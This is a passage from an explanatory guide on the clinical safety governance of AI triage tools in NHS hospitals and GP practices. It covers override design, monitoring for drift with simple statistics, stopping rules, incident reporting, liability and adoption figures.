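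Many organisations seem to have skipped this step. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the digital tools for which they received assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The figures cover digital health tools in general, not only AI. Without this documentation, a hospital has little to show an inquiry after something goes wrong, though its absence does not prove that a tool is dangerous.

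Organisations' legal duty is also weaker than the word "mandatory" in NHS England's guidance for general practice suggests. According to NHS England's review, they currently have to "have regard to" the standards. This means they must take the standards into account and should have a good reason for departing from them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions of the standards to impose a duty to comply, including on suppliers. An August 2026 analysis reported by BMJ Group, a medical publisher, found that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

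NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until new versions appear, a hospital can itself account for hazards they omit, such as drift, unannounced updates and staff deferring to the tool.

A hazard log also covers only the dangers that people have thought of, so it needs a new entry whenever an incident or an unusual monthly figure reveals another.

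### A right to override is not enough

When asked about errors, suppliers often point out that clinicians can override the tool. The ability to override protects patients only if clinicians have the time to examine them, enough information to disagree with the tool, and the authority to act on their own judgement.

The information should include what the patient said, the original observations and the tool's known weaknesses. A nurse's authority to change the tool's category depends partly on the design of the screen. If accepting a category takes one click but changing it requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, a busy nurse has a strong incentive to accept it. Changing the category should be as quick as accepting it, and raising a patient's urgency should never need permission.

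In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital uses AI to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child has a bleed inside the skull. The radiographer notices the abnormality but does not alert anyone, assuming the tool will flag it. The tool is not approved for children, so it does not prioritise the scan, and the report is several hours late. The radiographer needed to know which patients the tool covered, and the hospital needed a rule that staff report urgent findings directly whatever the software does. A right to override the tool would not have helped, because she never saw a wrong result to override.

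The Royal College of Radiologists recommends training simulations in which staff practise overriding wrong outputs away from real patients. A consultation draft of the college's *AI deployment fundamentals* also advises users to make their own interpretation before seeing the AI's, and suggests requiring an extra click to reveal it.

### Letting the tool raise urgency but not lower it

A safer default is to let the tool move patients up the queue but not down. Suppose an emergency department sees 9,000 patients a month, 180 of them critically ill. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 1,026 patients, or 11.4%. Nurses working alone would mark 1,500 patients as urgent. The tool and the nurses agree on 600 of the urgent patients, including 118 who are critically ill. All these figures are invented:

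| Rule | Patients treated as urgent | Critically ill patients found | Critically ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses decide alone | 1,500 | 140 | 40 |
| Tool decides alone | 1,026 | 144 | 36 |
| Tool can raise urgency but not lower it | 1,926 | 166 | 14 |

Used alone, the tool would identify slightly more critically ill patients than the nurses, but it would also move down the queue 22 patients whom the nurses had recognised as critically ill. Under the safer default, those 22 keep their places and the tool adds 26 whom the nurses missed.

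The drawback is that 426 more patients a month are marked urgent, or about 14 a day, and 400 of the 426 are false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking the extra patients takes nearly two and a half hours of nursing time a day. The urgent queue also grows by 28%, so some very sick patients may wait longer behind the false alarms.

The default can fail if nurses start to treat an unflagged patient as a safe one. The tool then lowers urgency in practice, whatever the written rule. The department can check for this by comparing how many unflagged patients nurses mark as urgent now with how many they marked during the silent trial. A sharp fall after launch would suggest that nurses are leaving the decision to the software.

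Some tools are meant to direct people away from busy services, and a rule against lowering a request's urgency would defeat their purpose. A GP practice that uses one to send patients to a pharmacy could instead have a clinician review those requests before the advice goes out. If that takes too long, the clinician could review a random sample and every request from groups that the tool has not been tested on. Sampling protects future patients by revealing errors, but patients whose requests are not reviewed could still receive wrong advice.

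### Reading the override log

Suppose nurses in this department are allowed to dismiss a flag after checking the patient. In one month they dismiss 300 of the 426 extra flags, and nine of those 300 patients turn out to be critically ill, so the department finds 157 critically ill patients instead of 166. The department can use its log to measure this difference between what the tool can detect and what patients gain from it.

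Dismissed patients were more likely to be critically ill (nine patients, or 3%) than the department's patients overall (2%). This suggests that the nurses' checks are too quick or miss something, and the nine records are the place to start looking.

Of the 426 flags, 400 were false alarms. Some of these were probably impossible to rule out at the desk, but an experienced nurse should be able to rule out more than three. If nurses had dismissed only three flags, the more likely explanation would be that dismissing a flag is difficult or that nobody is checking, and the manager would probably be wrong to report that staff trust the tool.

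Managers can also learn from when nurses override the tool. If overrides are common at 10 a.m. but almost never happen at 3 a.m., the night shift may be understaffed. If one nurse overrides the tool far more often than her colleagues, the manager should look at what happened to her patients before deciding that she is the problem. Staff who expect a reprimand for each override will stop overriding the tool, which will make the log useless.

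### What monthly counts can reveal

The same department can monitor the tool with two simple counts, the patients it flags and the critically ill patients it misses. Both vary by chance even if nothing has changed. The standard deviation is a measure of the usual size of this variation. For the 1,026 flags in a normal month it is

$$\sqrt{9000\times0.114\times(1-0.114)}\approx30$$

Results more than three standard deviations from normal are rarely due to chance. Here is how three changes would look after a month:

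| Change | Normal month | Month after the change | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rate rises from 11.4% to 15% | 1,026 flags | 1,350 flags | 10.7 |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | 36 patients missed | 54 patients missed | 3.4 |
| The same fall in a group with 18 critical cases | 3.6 patients missed | 5.4 patients missed | 1.1 |

The rise in alerts after an update would be obvious within days. Over three days the department would expect about 103 alerts and get 135, more than three standard deviations above the expected number. Mondays and flu outbreaks cause more variation than that standard deviation allows for, so the manager should compare each day with similar days in the department's records.

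The count would not show whether the rise was harmful. The update might have lowered the threshold, or more sick people might have arrived that week. Running the old version on the same patients would distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason for the contract to guarantee access to that version.

The fall in sensitivity is more dangerous and much harder to detect. It removes only 18 flags from a monthly total of 1,026, well within ordinary variation, so a dashboard of alerts would look normal. The department can identify the 18 extra missed patients only if it records every patient's outcome, including those the tool did not flag. Some may have gone home and then to another hospital, so the department may need regional records to find them.

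In the small group, the same fall could go unnoticed for most of a year, because the department takes ten months to see as many critical cases in this group as it sees overall in one month. Five or more missed patients would occur by chance in more than a quarter of normal months, so a month with five would not raise concern.

Retesting can reveal such a fault much sooner if an update caused it. In an afternoon, the department can run the old and new versions on the records of the group's 216 critically ill patients from the previous year. If the old version flags 173 and the new one 151, the hospital has good reason to refuse the update, and no patient has been harmed. But this test cannot detect a decline caused by changes in the patients or in how staff record their symptoms, so the monthly counts are still necessary.

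### When to stop and what to report

A hospital should write its rules for stopping the tool before launch, while nobody has staked their reputation on it. Each rule needs a numerical threshold, a named person who can act on it, and a fallback that staff can use the day the tool is stopped.

Choosing this number involves the same trade-off as choosing an alert threshold. If the department in the example starts an urgent review whenever the tool misses 47 or more critically ill patients in a month, it has about a 90% chance of catching the fall to 70% sensitivity in the first month. It would also hold a needless review about once every three years. A limit of 53 would almost eliminate needless reviews, but would catch the fall in the first month only about 60% of the time. Since a review takes a few days' work and a missed fault means 18 patients a month lose their early warning, 47 seems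 the better limit.

In a similar example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between the AI and staff about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The hospital could review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely. For more serious problems, it could suspend the tool. The draft deployment guidance is stricter about immediate and significant safety concerns, and advises hospitals to stop using the product until the supplier has fixed it.

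Keeping some flags on can be safer than switching everything off. A tool that can only raise urgency may still find patients whom nurses miss, even at 70% sensitivity. The department could keep those flags while it investigates, provided staff know that the tool is missing more patients. A tool that sends patients away from care should be switched off sooner, because each error can remove a patient from clinicians' view.

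A hospital can also stop using the tool for only some patients. In the hypothetical case of the child's head scan, the department kept using the tool for adults and moved every child's scan to the top of the list.

Hospitals need to report incidents externally, because another hospital may have the same fault. The Royal College of Radiologists advises reporting adverse incidents to the medical device regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved. Near misses count too, such as when a nurse corrects a wrong triage category before the patient is harmed. NHS England also asks practices to report incidents to the manufacturer, the commissioner and the national service for learning from patient safety events.

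Investigators need the inputs, score, threshold, software version and a copy of what the screen showed. Staff should save these immediately, because a later update may make it impossible to reproduce the score. Each month, the department should also review some of the critically ill patients whom the tool missed, even if nobody has complained. If a patient deteriorates at home after a low score, she and the nurse who saw her may never connect the deterioration with the score.

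### A patient's route to a person

Patients sometimes know their triage category is wrong before staff do. Whatever the law requires, a service can tell them in one sentence that software helped sort their request and that they can ask a clinician to review it.

The route for challenging a triage result has to bypass the tool. A patient with chest pain who has to fill in the same form again may get the same result. A phone number or a person at the desk would be better. The review should have a time limit that suits the possible danger, such as ten minutes in an emergency department. The reviewer should read the patient's own words before seeing the tool's category and be able to change that category immediately.

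In England's hospitals, Martha's Rule lets patients and families request an urgent review from a different team if they are worried that someone is deteriorating. A triage service could copy the principle, although its reviewers would see far more people with minor problems.

The service should count how many patients ask for a review and how many of them the reviewer moves up the queue. If the reviewer moves up 12 of 40 patients in a month, those 12 cases may reveal a pattern in the tool's mistakes. A month with no requests is harder to interpret, because patients may not know that they can ask. People who are confused or speak little English are probably the least likely to ask, and they may also be the people whose symptoms the tool assesses wrongly. Reviews on request therefore cannot replace checks that staff start themselves.

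### Who is liable when a patient comes to harm

Suppose a supplier updates a tool without warning and its sensitivity falls. Six weeks later, a man with sepsis receives a low score. The nurse, who has two minutes for each patient, accepts the score, and the man dies. His family could have grounds to question the conduct of the supplier, the hospital and the nurse.

An English court deciding whether the nurse was negligent would generally ask whether a responsible body of nurses would have acted as she did, and whether that practice is logically defensible. The tool's advice would be part of the evidence, but would not settle the question. Pointing to the software's low score would be a poor defence if the man was visibly very ill. She would have a much better defence if his observations were normal and she followed the department's procedure.

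The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so the claim would probably be against the hospital rather than the nurse. The hospital also has its own responsibilities, and its lawyers would have to explain why nobody acted when the number of missed patients rose in the first month, or why the department did not count them. A signed safety case would help only if the hospital had carried out the controls listed in it. The nurse could still face questions from her professional regulator even if the hospital paid the compensation.

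The supplier may have broken its contract by not announcing the update, but the hospital would find this hard to prove if the contract did not require notice. Product liability is another possible route. A 1987 British law makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unclear how far it applies to software that a hospital downloads or uses online.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. A supplier can be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This shifts some of the burden of opacity to the company best able to reduce it. The directive does not apply in England, so an English hospital has to get similar protection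 from its contract.

A manager should read the liability clauses with this case in mind. A liability cap of one year's fees would cover very little of a claim for a brain injury. She should also object to a clause that makes the clinician responsible for every decision, since the clinician can't see the model, control its updates or decide how many nurses are on duty. The hospital can accept responsibility for staffing and monitoring, and the supplier for undisclosed changes, known faults and inaccurate documents.

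### How many hospitals check, and what small ones can share

The best figures on local testing come from the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the federal health technology office (ASTP), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Local testing was less common. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study in which 61% of hospitals that used predictive models evaluated their accuracy locally and 44% assessed them for bias. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that the study's data came from a 2023 survey.

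*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a 2024 national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored tools after launch. Most of those hospitals had no continuous check for drift.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor any single tool. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used survey answers of this kind, counted a hospital as monitoring its predictive AI if it reported monitoring most or all of it, so a hospital could qualify without checking its triage tool. The survey also relied on hospitals' own accounts, and a hospital that looks at a dashboard once a year may describe that as monitoring.

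Small hospitals have the most difficulty. Healthcare Dive reports that 86% of hospitals in larger health systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* adds that medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals and those in larger systems were more likely to test their models locally. The English figures from Oskrochi and colleagues cover safety documents, so they do not show how many NHS organisations test their tools.

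Governing a tool is even harder for a GP surgery than for a small hospital. If three patients a month report a true emergency through its online form, the surgery needs five years to see as many emergencies as the department in the example sees in a month. It also has little bargaining power over a contract on its own, and may not employ anyone qualified to be a Clinical Safety Officer.

Surgeries and small hospitals can share much of the work. They can buy together and insist on the same contract terms, pay one analyst to test each update, and use one set of designed cases. If ten departments of similar size combine their counts for a small patient group, they can see in a month what each would need ten months to see alone, as long as they use the same software version and threshold. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry that hospitals can use to find others with the same imaging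 tool. A similar registry for triage software would let a surgery ask other users whether they had seen the same strange result.

NHS England suggests that practices without the necessary expertise ask their local network or commissioner for advice. Regional health boards can also help with parts of the DCB0160 assessment, but each practice remains responsible for operating the tool safely. For example, a shared safety officer can write most of the hazard log for twenty practices, but each practice still has to decide who will read the urgent flags at 5 p.m. on a Friday.
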